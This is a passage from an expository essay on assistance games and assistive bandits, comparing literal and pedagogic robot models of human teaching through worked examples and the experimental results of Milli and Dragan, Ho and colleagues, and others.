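One likely reason for the third case is that an upper-credible-limit learner often switches to explore another arm. A robot that assumes she follows win-stay-lose-shift interprets every switch as a sign of a bad outcome.

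The robot trained with the Gittins learner hurt performance for five of the six kinds of people, including the Gittins learner, but the upper-credible-limit learner gained 0.74 from it. Chan and colleagues nevertheless write that this robot hurt performance across the board.

The robot trained with the ε-greedy learner was the most reliable, helping all four suboptimal learners with gains from 0.33 to 2.13. This fits the earlier proof that one schedule of trials works for any noisily greedy person, although the trained network had to find its own strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest looking for groups of learners whom the same robot can help, which would be easier than identifying each person's exact rule. Five artificial rules are too few to tell how many such groups exist, or whether people belong to any of them.

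### When watching costs a turn

In the standard assistive bandit, the person suggests a choice each round, and the robot can ignore it without penalty. Chan and colleagues also tested two versions in which the robot can find out what the person would choose only by letting her choose.

In one version, the robot and the person take turns. The robot has to act in some early rounds, when it knows little, and the person has to act in some late rounds, when the robot may already know the best arm and she may still choose a worse one. In the other version, the robot decides at the start of each round whether to pull an arm itself or let her pull one.

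Robots with the correct model reduced the regret of the ε-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and upper-credible-limit learners in both versions. Robots that assumed noisy optimality were worse than no help in almost every case. Win-stay-lose-shift became much less attractive, because the person now receives the outcomes of her own informative choices. After a bad bowl of noodles, Ana eats at the bakery and loses 0.2 in reward on average, even if the app inferred months ago that noodles are better.

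When the robot could choose who acted, it learned a three-phase strategy that nobody had programmed. It first pulled all the arms about equally often, so that the person could form a good estimate of each. It then let her choose and watched. For the remaining rounds, it pulled the arm she seemed to prefer. A robot trained with a noisily optimal person skipped the initial exploration, because that person had nothing to learn. The best robot in the tea-or-coffee example behaves the same way, but its strategy can be worked out by hand.

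*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) also concerns a program whose recommendations affect what a person learns. The program recommends which features of a case she should look at, and she guesses the others from experience. Earlier work found that a fixed recommendation rule is optimal if the features are unrelated. The paper shows that a fixed rule can fail when the features are correlated, because each recommendation then also changes how well she guesses the features she hasn't seen.

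### When the person has the last word

Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, reversed the roles and used real people. They recruited 52 participants through Mechanical Turk to play six slot machines, which each paid between 0 and 4 points, for 30 rounds at a time. The participant first named a machine, then saw which one a program would pick, and could then play any of them. Both could see the payouts, so the experiment tests whether a good learner makes a good adviser, but not whether a robot can infer anything from a learner's choices.

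People playing alone had an average regret of 23, as did a program that used the upper-confidence-bound rule. A version of the program that explored less as the end approached had 22. When the two programs advised people, the difference between the programs grew from 1 point to 6. The team with the better program had less regret than either the people or the program alone.

A program that did worse alone wasn't always a worse adviser. An ε-greedy program that picked at random 10% of the time had a regret of 36 alone, 13 more than the upper-confidence-bound program. Yet people did about equally well with either program. Their regret was 2 points lower with the ε-greedy one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

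Participants switched to the program's choice after seeing its suggestion in only about 4% of rounds, or roughly once per game. But the programs influenced which machines participants named first in later rounds. Pandya and colleagues also found two groups among the participants: some explored at first and then settled down, while others explored at a steady rate. Most people in the first group got their best score with the program that explored less over time, and nearly 40% of those in the second group got theirs with the ε-greedy program, which also explores at a steady rate. The researchers found these groups by looking at the results of a small sample, so the idea that people learn best from a program that explores as they do needs a separate test.

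### Curiosity and speed

How much a person explores also affects how easily a system can learn from her. In Yao and colleagues' recommender model, a number α describes how willing the user is to try things. Her margin of error for each item is proportional to √α, so a user with a high α accepts recommendations that a more cautious user would reject.

Before the system can trust her rejections, she has to have accepted enough items. With K items and a tolerated error probability of δ, and with margins that otherwise have the standard form, the proof requires

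(2K/δ)^(1/α) acceptances.

For 20 items and δ = 0.1, that makes 400 acceptances if α is 1, 20 if α is 2, and 160,000 if α is ½. A cautious user may dismiss a good item after one or two bad experiences, and ruling that out takes much more experience.

Curiosity slows the method's second phase, when the system tries to eliminate the inferior items. A curious user keeps accepting these items until she is very sure that something else is better, and the number of recommendations needed grows roughly in proportion to α. Her acceptances are also weaker evidence of her tastes than her rejections, because she may accept an item merely because she is unsure about it, but rejects one only when she is confident that another is better.

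How quickly the learner learns also matters. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, the system offers the user two items in each round and sees which one she takes. It keeps a set of tastes she might have and uses her choices to rule some out, but only once she has enough experience of similar items for her choice to be reliable. A number γ between 0 and ½ describes how slowly her estimates improve and how strongly she explores. Ignoring logarithms, the regret after T rounds grows no faster than T^(½ + γ). Playing 100 times as many rounds multiplies this bound by about 10 if γ is close to 0, by about 32 if γ is ¼, and by 100 if γ is ½, where the bound no longer guarantees that regret per round falls.

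This appears to contradict Proposition 5, where the robot can help the person perfectly even though she never settles on the best arm, but the two robots know different things about her. The recommender doesn't need to know the user's learning rule or whether she is an optimist or a pessimist. It relies on her estimates eventually being right, so a slow learner is hard to help. The robot in Proposition 5 has to know exactly how she reacts to each reward, but doesn't rely on her judgement.

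### Biased people

Other information can make up for uninformative suggestions. In Koller and colleagues' risk-averse extension, the robot can work out for itself how often each arm produces each kind of outcome, so the person's suggestions only have to reveal how much she values each kind. But when the riskier arm was better, the robot recovered only a small part of the reward she lost by being cautious. Koller and colleagues think part of the remaining error arises because her risk aversion also changes how she explores.

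*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives the robot even more information. The robot sees the size of the reward after every round, and the person already knows what she wants, though this may change from one round to the next. So the robot has to learn from her action what she wants today, whereas the app has to learn from Ana's suggestion how yesterday's lunch was.

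Some biases make people's reward functions easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who knew their reward function but planned badly in one of eight ways, such as being too optimistic or thinking only a few steps ahead. In one test, a driver with one of four possible reward functions had to merge into traffic. Identifying the right function requires 2 bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all four and revealed almost nothing. One who planned only three steps ahead sometimes drove off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and her behaviour revealed about 1 bit.

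In a set of small random decision problems, seven of the eight biases made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality, at least at their most favourable strength. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory. These results assume the observer knows the bias. An observer that assumed noisy optimality instead could end up with a worse estimate than it started with. Knowing the kind of bias but not its exact strength was often enough. This is more encouraging than the results for the ε-greedy learner, who gained only from a robot with the correct rule, but the people in these problems weren't learning about their rewards.

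### Informing without teaching

A win-stay-lose-shift person's choices give the robot all the information it needs, but she isn't teaching it. *The cultural evolution of teaching* describes two definitions of teaching. Evolutionary biologists say that an individual teaches if it changes its behaviour only when a naive observer is present, gains nothing immediately from the change, and helps the observer to learn. Many psychologists also require that the teacher intends to help. Ana would switch to the bakery after a bad bowl of noodles whether or not an app was recording her choices, so she isn't teaching by either definition.

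If she says "bakery" after every good lunch because she knows the app will decode it, she is teaching by both definitions. In an intermediate case, she might gradually become more consistent because the app then orders better lunches, without thinking about what it learns from her. A biologist could call that teaching if she did it only with the app, but a psychologist who requires intention would not. Chan, Critch and Dragan suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would make an accidental source of information deliberate.

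The difference matters because the same suggestion can mean opposite things. Suppose Ana uses her code, but the app interprets her suggestions as win-stay-lose-shift. When she says "bakery" after a good noodle lunch, the app records a bad lunch, and when she says "noodle bar" after a bad noodle lunch, it records a good one. It reads her bakery lunches correctly because the code and the rule agree there. In the app's records, noodles succeed 30% of the time and the bakery 50%, so it settles on the bakery. Ana has become pedagogic, meaning that she acts to inform the app, but it learns the wrong answer because it misinterprets her code.

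## Should the robot assume that the person is teaching it?

Ana's code failed because the app interpreted a deliberate message as an ordinary reaction to lunch. An app can also make the opposite mistake and read a message into a choice that Ana made without thinking about the app. A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach the robot has to decide which mistake to risk. Most research on this question concerns people who already know what they want.

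### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, which it called CIRL. The game is a Markov decision process with two players, a person and a robot, who both act and receive the same reward. The reward function depends on a parameter θ, which the person sees at the start. The robot knows only how likely each value of θ is. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected total reward.

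The man who has eaten in the same town for twenty years is in this position with his lunch app. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two reasons why standard IRL doesn't quite fit such cases. First, a robot that watched someone in the morning and adopted their reward function would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the person's reward. More seriously, IRL assumes the person acts as if the robot weren't there. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it, because the learner never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

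An assistance game doesn't require the person to teach the robot, but she benefits from teaching it because a robot that knows θ can earn her more reward. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

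Suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so an expert working alone would make two staples. If the person does this, a robot that expects an expert will infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot will infer that θ is 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot's items are worth 4.1 more. In general, making one of each leads to a total of 51 and making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), so one of each is better once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it stays better until θ reaches 51/92, or about 0.554. An expert working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

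Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that watched a demonstration on a grid and then acted there itself. They drew 500 reward functions at random, and the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. In one example, the expert went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, while the teacher visited both areas of high reward. The robot always assumed it was watching an expert, so people can benefit from teaching a robot even when it doesn't assume they are teaching.

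Some people already act this way. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell mentioned users of recommender systems who avoid clicking on an item because the system would then show them more items like it.

### Literal and pedagogic

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish four kinds of player, each of which reasons about the one before:

1. The literal person acts to get reward.
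2. The literal robot infers the reward function on the assumption that the person is literal.
3. The pedagogic person acts to inform a literal robot.
4. The pedagogic robot infers the reward function on the assumption that the person is pedagogic.

Some researchers call the pedagogic robot "pragmatic", by analogy with a listener who considers why a speaker chose particular words. The levels could continue with a person who teaches a pedagogic robot, and so on.

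In the paperclip example, a person with θ = 0.49 who makes one of each is being pedagogic. A literal robot would infer that θ is exactly 0.5, and a pedagogic robot would infer that it lies between 0.446 and 0.554. Both would make 50 of each, so the robot's assumption doesn't matter here, though it matters a great deal in other tasks.

### The case for pedagogic robots

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, simulated a person and a robot cooking together. In one example, the person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing she wants salad, which needs spinach. On her second turn she does nothing. A literal robot still doesn't work out what she wants. Given the same behaviour, a pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it makes soup.

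Fisac and colleagues then compared a literal pair with a pedagogic pair on a problem with four recipes. The table shows how often each pair cooked the right recipe, depending on how randomly the person chose.

| Person's choices | Literal pair | Pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (very random) | 24% | 29% |
| Temperature 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| No randomness | 71% | 100% |

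At a temperature of 0.4, the pedagogic pair did about as well as the literal pair did with a perfectly rational person.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a similar advantage and explained its source in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, the person wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). The robot begins with the meat. A literal person is equally likely to start with any of the three ingredients if she wants soup, and with meat or bread if she wants a sandwich. If she starts with bread, a literal robot that initially considered both meals equally likely now believes with probability 0.6 that she wants a sandwich, so it could easily be wrong.

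A pedagogic person starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but the pedagogic robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich, because she would have started with tomatoes for soup. In tests with different numbers of recipes, the pedagogic pair always made the right meal, while the literal pair failed up to half the time.

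The pedagogic solution used to be very hard to compute, because a planner had to consider every way the person's actions could depend on what she wanted. With three possible actions and four recipes, there are 3⁴ = 81 ways. Malik and colleagues avoid listing them. For any plan the robot might follow, a person who knows θ can work out her best action directly, so the planner needs to consider only that action. With four recipes, the earlier exact method ran out of memory, while theirs took 0.16 seconds. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions, and describes earlier assistance games as having about ten or fewer.

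These comparisons change the person and the robot together, so they don't show how well a pedagogic robot, which expects to be taught, does with a literal person. Malik and colleagues also tested that pairing, using four recipes. With a pedagogic person, their pedagogic robots made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if she chose somewhat randomly. With a literal person, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she wasn't. Malik and colleagues conclude that it is important for people to teach, but a robot's designer can't make them do so.

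### The grass example

Milli and Dragan use a simple case to compare the two mistakes. A robot knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed, and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed by watching a person walk to a goal. If grass is forbidden, everyone takes the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

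Suppose the robot starts at even odds. If the person walks on the grass, both robots know that it is allowed. If she takes the pavement, the literal robot reasons that she would do so for certain if grass were forbidden and half the time if it were allowed. It therefore believes that grass is forbidden with probability

1/(1 + ½) = 2/3

The pedagogic robot reasons that she would have walked on the grass if she could, so it is certain that grass is forbidden.

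One way to score the robots is by squared error. If grass is forbidden, a robot that believes this with probability 2/3 has an error of (1 − 2/3)² = 1/9. If grass is allowed, the same belief has an error of (2/3)² = 4/9. A literal person takes the pavement only half the time when grass is allowed, so the literal robot's average error with her in that case is 2/9.

| Robot | Person | Error if forbidden | Error if allowed | Average |
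|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 1/9 | 0 | 1/18 |
| Literal | Literal | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The pedagogic robot is too confident with a literal person. This is worse here than the literal robot being too cautious with a pedagogic person, because the overconfident robot is sometimes certain of something false.

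Assuming that the person is teaching also stops the robot from asking questions. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for a wrong guess and 0.1 points for asking for the answer. After seeing the person take the pavement, the literal robot has a one in three chance of guessing wrong, so it asks. The pedagogic robot expects no benefit from asking, so it guesses. With a literal person, the literal robot loses 0.075 points on average and the pedagogic robot loses 0.25.

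If the robot only has to name the more likely rule, its assumption makes no difference, because both robots answer "forbidden" after seeing her take the pavement.

### Why the ranking holds in general

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs have the same ranking, with ties possible, in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pedagogic robot, and U for the expected payoff of a pair. Then

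U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof has one step for each inequality:

1. With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one. This assumes that the pedagogic robot best-responds to her, meaning that no other policy would earn more with her.
2. With a literal robot, the pedagogic person does at least as well as the literal one. This assumes that she does no worse by teaching than she did before.
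3. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one. This assumes that the literal robot best-responds to her.

The original paper defines the person's improvement without the first level, which step 2 needs. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) includes that level in the definition.

The person doesn't have to be a perfect teacher. Suppose that when grass is allowed, she walks on it only three times in four. After she takes the pavement, a pedagogic robot that accounts for this assigns probability 4/5 to grass being forbidden. The average errors are then 0.10 for the pedagogic pair, 0.11 for the literal robot with the pedagogic person, 0.17 for the literal pair and 0.18 for the pedagogic robot with the literal person. The order is the same as with a perfect teacher, but the differences are smaller.

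The ranking means that the literal robot's results with both kinds of people lie between the pedagogic robot's best and worst results. The literal robot is therefore safer for a designer who wants to avoid the worst outcome, but it is not necessarily better on average. If the designer knows that the person is pedagogic, the pedagogic robot is at least as good, by step 1. In the original grass example, the two robots have the same average error when 60% of people are pedagogic, and the pedagogic robot does better above that. A robot that allows for both kinds of people can do better than either. At 60%, it would assign a probability of 0.83 to grass being forbidden after seeing someone take the pavement, and its average error would be 0.083, compared with 0.1 for the other two.

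### Knowing how the person teaches

Step 1 requires the robot to know both that the person is teaching and how she teaches. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to ask for the blue object seems natural, but pressing blue to ask for the red one works just as well if both the person and the robot expect it. If they expect different codes, the robot always brings the wrong object.

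In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell described this as a tension between information and robustness. With an agreed code, a person can tell a robot almost anything about what she wants, but a small mismatch in how they interpret the code could make the robot do the opposite. A robot that copies what she does learns less, but she only has to be able to do roughly what she wants, and she is less likely to make a mistake when the consequences would be serious.

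Ana's code from the previous section violates the assumption behind step 2, because the app served her better before she started to teach. Someone who teaches in a way the robot misunderstands can do worse than someone who doesn't try to teach.

Two players can also develop a code as they go. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives learning rules for a person and a robot who play repeatedly. It measures regret as the total shortfall from about 63% of the reward that the best pair of policies would earn, because no efficient method can guarantee more under a standard assumption in computer science. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret after T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4) if the players start without a shared code, and no faster than √T if they have one for coordinating the robot's policy. For 10,000 rounds, those expressions equal 1,000 and 100. These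 guarantees require both players to follow the prescribed rules, which a real person may not do.

### Can the person correct the robot?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pedagogic robots against Milli and Dragan's argument. They point out that one action can tell a literal robot only so much, however rational the person is. Suppose the robot gives her true goal a probability of b beforehand and there is one other possible goal. If k actions are equally good for the true goal, and all of them are among m equally good actions for the other goal, then one of those k actions raises the literal robot's belief to at most

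mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

When grass is forbidden, k = 1 and m = 2. The limit is then 2/3 if b = 1/2, as calculated above, and 0.46 if b = 0.3. In the second case, a robot that acts on the more likely rule would walk on forbidden grass even after watching her avoid it. A second demonstration would raise its belief to 0.63, but she may not have time to give one. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes from four blocks. If the literal robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person may be unable to stop it from building that shape.

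A pedagogic robot doesn't have this limit, because it gives special weight to the action that best distinguishes the person's goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it therefore gives her more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of her is accurate. They also identify a class of games in which she can make her goal clear with one action. In these games, the best pair of policies is easy to compute.

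The argument works for a person who knows which actions the robot will respond to. A literal person who takes the pavement for no particular reason also has a strong effect on the pedagogic robot, but without knowing or intending it. A more responsive robot gives a person more control only if she can predict how it will interpret her actions.

### Teaching while still learning

All the assistance games above assume that the person knows the reward function. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked how realistic this was, Hadfield-Menell replied that the model was wrong but perhaps useful, and pointed to the assistive bandit as a version without this assumption.

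In the grass example, suppose the person is new to the park and her belief about the rule is right 80% of the time. She is pedagogic, so she walks on the grass if she thinks it is allowed and takes the pavement if she doesn't. The pedagogic robot is certain after either choice and wrong 20% of the time, so its average error is 0.2. The literal robot now does slightly better, with an average error of 0.19, even though the person is teaching. This is because the pedagogic robot assumes that she knows the rule, and so no longer best-responds to her. With these numbers, the pedagogic robot does better only if she is right more than five times in six. A robot that knew how reliable she was would have an average error of 0.16.

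Milli and Dragan's proof applies to any game with a shared payoff, including the assistive bandit, so it doesn't require the person to know the reward function. But when she doesn't know it, the levels have to start from a learner. Literal Ana follows some learning rule, and the literal robot best-responds to that rule. A robot that assumes she is noisily optimal is not the literal robot in this ranking, so the proof gives no reason to think it is safe.

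Pedagogic Ana also has to decide what to teach. She could teach the app her current opinion. After one bad noodle lunch, she would then suggest the bakery as clearly as she could, and an app that took this as her settled taste would stop ordering noodles. She could instead tell the app how each lunch went. If it started out treating every success rate for noodles as equally likely, one bad lunch would lower its estimate of that rate from 1/2 to 1/3, and it could order noodles again to find out more.

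How much she can gain from teaching depends on how much her ordinary choices already reveal. If she plays win-stay-lose-shift and each lunch is either good or bad, an app programmed with her rule does as well as any bandit player could. Teaching can't improve on that, so the first three payoffs in the ranking are equal, and an app that assumes she is teaching can only do as well or worse. If she uses Thompson sampling, her suggestions reveal much less, so she could gain more by telling the app how her lunches went. But an app that assumed she was doing this would misinterpret her suggestions if she went on choosing as before.

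## What happened when the two assumptions were tested on people?

In theory, a pedagogic robot does best with a person who teaches, if it knows how she teaches. To test this on real people, Milli and Dragan tried both robots on demonstrations that psychologists had collected a few years earlier.

### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people doing a task with people showing it to someone else. In their first experiment, participants recruited through Mechanical Turk moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Half only had to reach the goal, while the other half also had to show a partner which goal was the right one. Reaching the goal was enough to show this, but people who were showing still preferred routes that ruled out the other goals early. They took such a route an average of 1.82 times for each of the two goals where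 it made a difference, compared with 1.05 times in the group that only had to reach the goal.

Milli and Dragan used the data from the second experiment. Sixty people took part, and 58 provided complete data, 29 in each group. Participants moved a circle across a grid of coloured tiles to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were worth 0 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point.

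After some practice, everyone played one round with each of the eight reward functions. The researchers told them which colours were safe, so they already knew the reward function. The doing group just collected points. The showing group did the same, but the researchers told them that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid. Each person in the showing group would receive a bonus equal to what the other person earned.

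People in the doing group went more or less straight to the goal. Those in the showing group took detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth between safe tiles.

| Average | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first such visit | 82% | 87% |
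| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Crossing an orange tile once may be a short cut, but someone who crosses it three times probably wants you to notice that it is safe. The two groups earned about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lower the score. People might teach less when they have to give something up to do it.

Ho and colleagues modelled showing as a choice among demonstrations according to what a literal observer would conclude from each:

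P(demonstration | reward function) ∝ (the observer's resulting belief in that reward function)^α

The number α describes how hard the demonstrator tries to teach. In the grass example, suppose walking on the grass is allowed. If the demonstrator walks on it, the literal robot assigns probability 1 to the truth, and if she takes the pavement, it assigns 1/3. With α = 1, she walks on the grass with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. This probability rises to 9/10 with α = 2 and to almost 1 with α = 5.

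Ho and colleagues also gave the demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, which recovered the reward function more accurately from the showing group's demonstrations than from the doing group's. Real people's teaching can therefore help a literal robot, as simulated teaching did in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid test.

### Both robots on the same demonstrations

Milli and Dragan took their models of the two kinds of people from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. The literal person follows the exponential rule. The pedagogic person does too, but she also values each move for what it teaches a literal robot:

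value of a move = points + κ × (increase in the robot's belief in the true reward function)

If κ is 10, a move that raises the robot's belief from 1/8 to 1/4 is worth an extra 1.25 points to her. She would take a detour over a safe tile for that, but she wouldn't step on a dangerous one, which would lose her 2 points. Unlike the formula with α, this version lets her weigh teaching against her own reward at every step.

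Each robot started by giving every reward function a probability of 1/8, updated these probabilities after every move, and named the most likely function at the end. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. The table ranks the four pairs by how often the robot was right.

| Rank | Predicted by the theory | Observed with real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedagogic robot, showing group | Literal robot, showing group |
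| 2 | Literal robot, showing group | Pedagogic robot, showing group |
| 3 | Literal robot, doing group | Literal robot, doing group |
| 4 | Pedagogic robot, doing group | Pedagogic robot, doing group |

As the theory predicts, the literal robot inferred the reward function more accurately than the pedagogic robot from people who were just doing the task. The pedagogic robot also did significantly worse with this group than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach, so wrongly assuming that people were teaching reduced accuracy more than failing to recognise that they were. Surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot was right slightly less often than the literal one.

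The difference between the top two was not statistically significant and comes from one task with about 30 people in each group, so it is weak evidence that a literal robot is better with teachers. But the pedagogic robot was supposed to have a clear advantage here, and that advantage didn't appear with real people. Milli and Dragan conclude that, in practice, the robot should be literal whether or not people are teaching.

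On demonstrations generated by the models rather than by people, the pedagogic robot did beat the literal one when the simulated person was pedagogic. The problem is therefore that real teachers differ from the model of a teacher. The ranking proof requires the robot to best-respond to the actual person teaching it, but with real people the pedagogic robot was best-responding to the model.

### Teachers who don't always teach

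Milli and Dragan attribute this to some people in the showing group behaving literally. When they compared how well the two models described each participant, the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the doing group, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the showing group. The rest of the showing group may have misunderstood the instructions, not bothered, or taught in a way that the model doesn't capture.

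They then simulated a showing group in which people followed the pedagogic model 70% of the time and the literal model otherwise. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed, as the ranking would suggest.

A second version mixes the two models within each person. At every step the person follows the pedagogic model with some probability and the literal model otherwise. A probability of 0.5 fitted the group best, and at that value the pedagogic robot still got 97% right. But the best value varied a lot between people, with some clustering towards 0 and 1. When Milli and Dragan simulated each person with her own value, the robot's accuracy fell to 90% again.

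A mixture of 99% one model and 1% the other fitted the showing group far better than either model alone. The likely reason is that people sometimes make moves that a pure model rates as nearly impossible. If a model gives a move a probability of one in a million, a single such move sharply lowers the model's score. Mixing in 1% of a model that gives the same move a probability of one half raises the figure to about one in 200. The improvement shows that both pure models give some moves too little probability, but it is weaker evidence of how often people teach.

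Literal behaviour in the showing group explains only part of the result. In these simulations, a pedagogic robot that is right 90% of the time would still beat the literal robot, but with real people it didn't. Something else about how people teach must have caused its errors, and Milli and Dragan don't know what. They argue that the best reason to prefer the literal robot is that it performed better when people departed from the model in ways nobody had anticipated.

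### Why better predictions can give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that the pedagogic robot's inferences didn't improve when they gave it a more accurate model of people, the mixture that had fitted the showing group much better. They point out that a model can become better at predicting what people do while becoming worse for inferring what they want.

The proof is an example with nine observations, which we can restate as choices of where to eat lunch. Three people prefer noodles and six prefer bread. An observer sees each of them go to the noodle bar, the bakery or a food hall that sells both.

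| | Noodle bar | Food hall | Bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noodle-lovers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bread-lovers | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two models predict that noodle-lovers go to the noodle bar with probability 2/3 and to the food hall with probability 1/3. The first model also predicts that bread-lovers go to the bakery with probability 2/3 and to the food hall with probability 1/3, which matches the data. The second model wrongly reverses these two probabilities.

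Each model's score is the product of the probabilities it gives to the nine choices. The first model scores (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ ≈ 0.0033 and the second scores (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0008, so the first model's score is four times as high.

Now suppose the observer has to work out each person's taste from where they went, starting at even odds. Anyone at the noodle bar must prefer noodles and anyone at the bakery must prefer bread, whichever model the observer uses. Only the three people at the food hall are in doubt. The first model says that both types are equally likely to go there, so the observer gives each person's true taste a probability of 1/2, and the product is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. The second model says that a bread-lover is twice as likely to go there. The observer gives the noodle-lover's true taste a probability of 1/3 and each bread-lover's 2/3, and the product is

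(1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148

The model that predicts less accurately gives better inferences. The last expression should be squared, because only two bread-lovers went to the food hall. Both the original paper and Milli's dissertation print a cube instead, which would make the expression about 0.099 and reverse the conclusion.

The example depends on the observer starting at even odds even though six of the nine people prefer bread. The second model's mistake happens to compensate for these wrong starting odds. An observer who started with the correct odds of two to one would score 0.148 with the first model and 0.128 with the second, so the better predictor would have the better score. Milli and Dragan's robots started with the correct odds because every participant demonstrated all eight reward functions, so this effect can't explain their results.

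A model can predict a person's behaviour better overall and still be worse for inferring the reward function, because most of what she does on the grid has little to do with which colours are safe. The model can gain a lot of accuracy by predicting whether she goes left or right around a white tile, and lose a little in predicting how much more often she crosses orange when orange is safe. Only the second prediction matters for the inference. An exactly correct model would avoid this problem, but nobody has an exact model of how people teach. Milli and Dragan suggest choosing the model that gives the best inferences rather than the best predictions. This is harder to compute because every adjustment to the model changes its probabilities under all the reward functions at once.

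They also suggest helping the person teach instead. People may find a simple robot easier to understand, and therefore easier to teach.

### Evidence that it helps to know someone is teaching

Ho and colleagues' 2018 paper gives evidence for the opposite conclusion. They showed the 464 demonstrations from the earlier experiment to new participants, who each watched one and judged whether each of the three colours was safe. They told some observers, but not others, that the demonstrator knew someone was watching and was trying to show which colours were safe.

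Demonstrations from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5, and the hint multiplied them by 1.14. If an observer would otherwise have judged 75% of the colours correctly, the first effect would raise that to about 82% and the second to about 77%. Observers therefore did slightly better when they assumed that they were being taught, but this effect only just reached statistical significance and was much smaller than the effect of the demonstrator actually teaching.

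Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, report the same experiment in more detail. They found no sign that the hint helped more with the showing group than with the doing group. This fits poorly with the pedagogic account, under which a false hint should do harm. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference, and the hint may simply have made people watch more carefully.

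The 2020 paper also tested computer observers on the same demonstrations, and they showed the same general pattern as the human observers. This is hard to reconcile with Milli and Dragan's result. One difference is that Ho and colleagues measured the probability an observer gave to the right answer for each colour, while Milli and Dragan counted a guess as correct only if all three colours were right. An observer can therefore do better on one measure and worse on the other.

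The showing group was almost certainly teaching. Ho and colleagues tested whether their model fit people's moves better when it assumed that people wanted to inform the observer. This assumption made no significant difference for the doing group, but it improved the fit for the showing group by far more than chance could explain (p < 10⁻³⁹), even though the model without teaching could be fitted with any amount of randomness in the demonstrator's moves. This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan, because it tests how well the model predicts people's moves.

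One of the computer observers inferred both the reward function and whether the demonstrator was trying to teach, instead of assuming the demonstrator's intent. It gave the showing group a higher probability of teaching than the doing group, so the moves contain some evidence of whether a demonstrator is teaching.

### How wrong can the model be?

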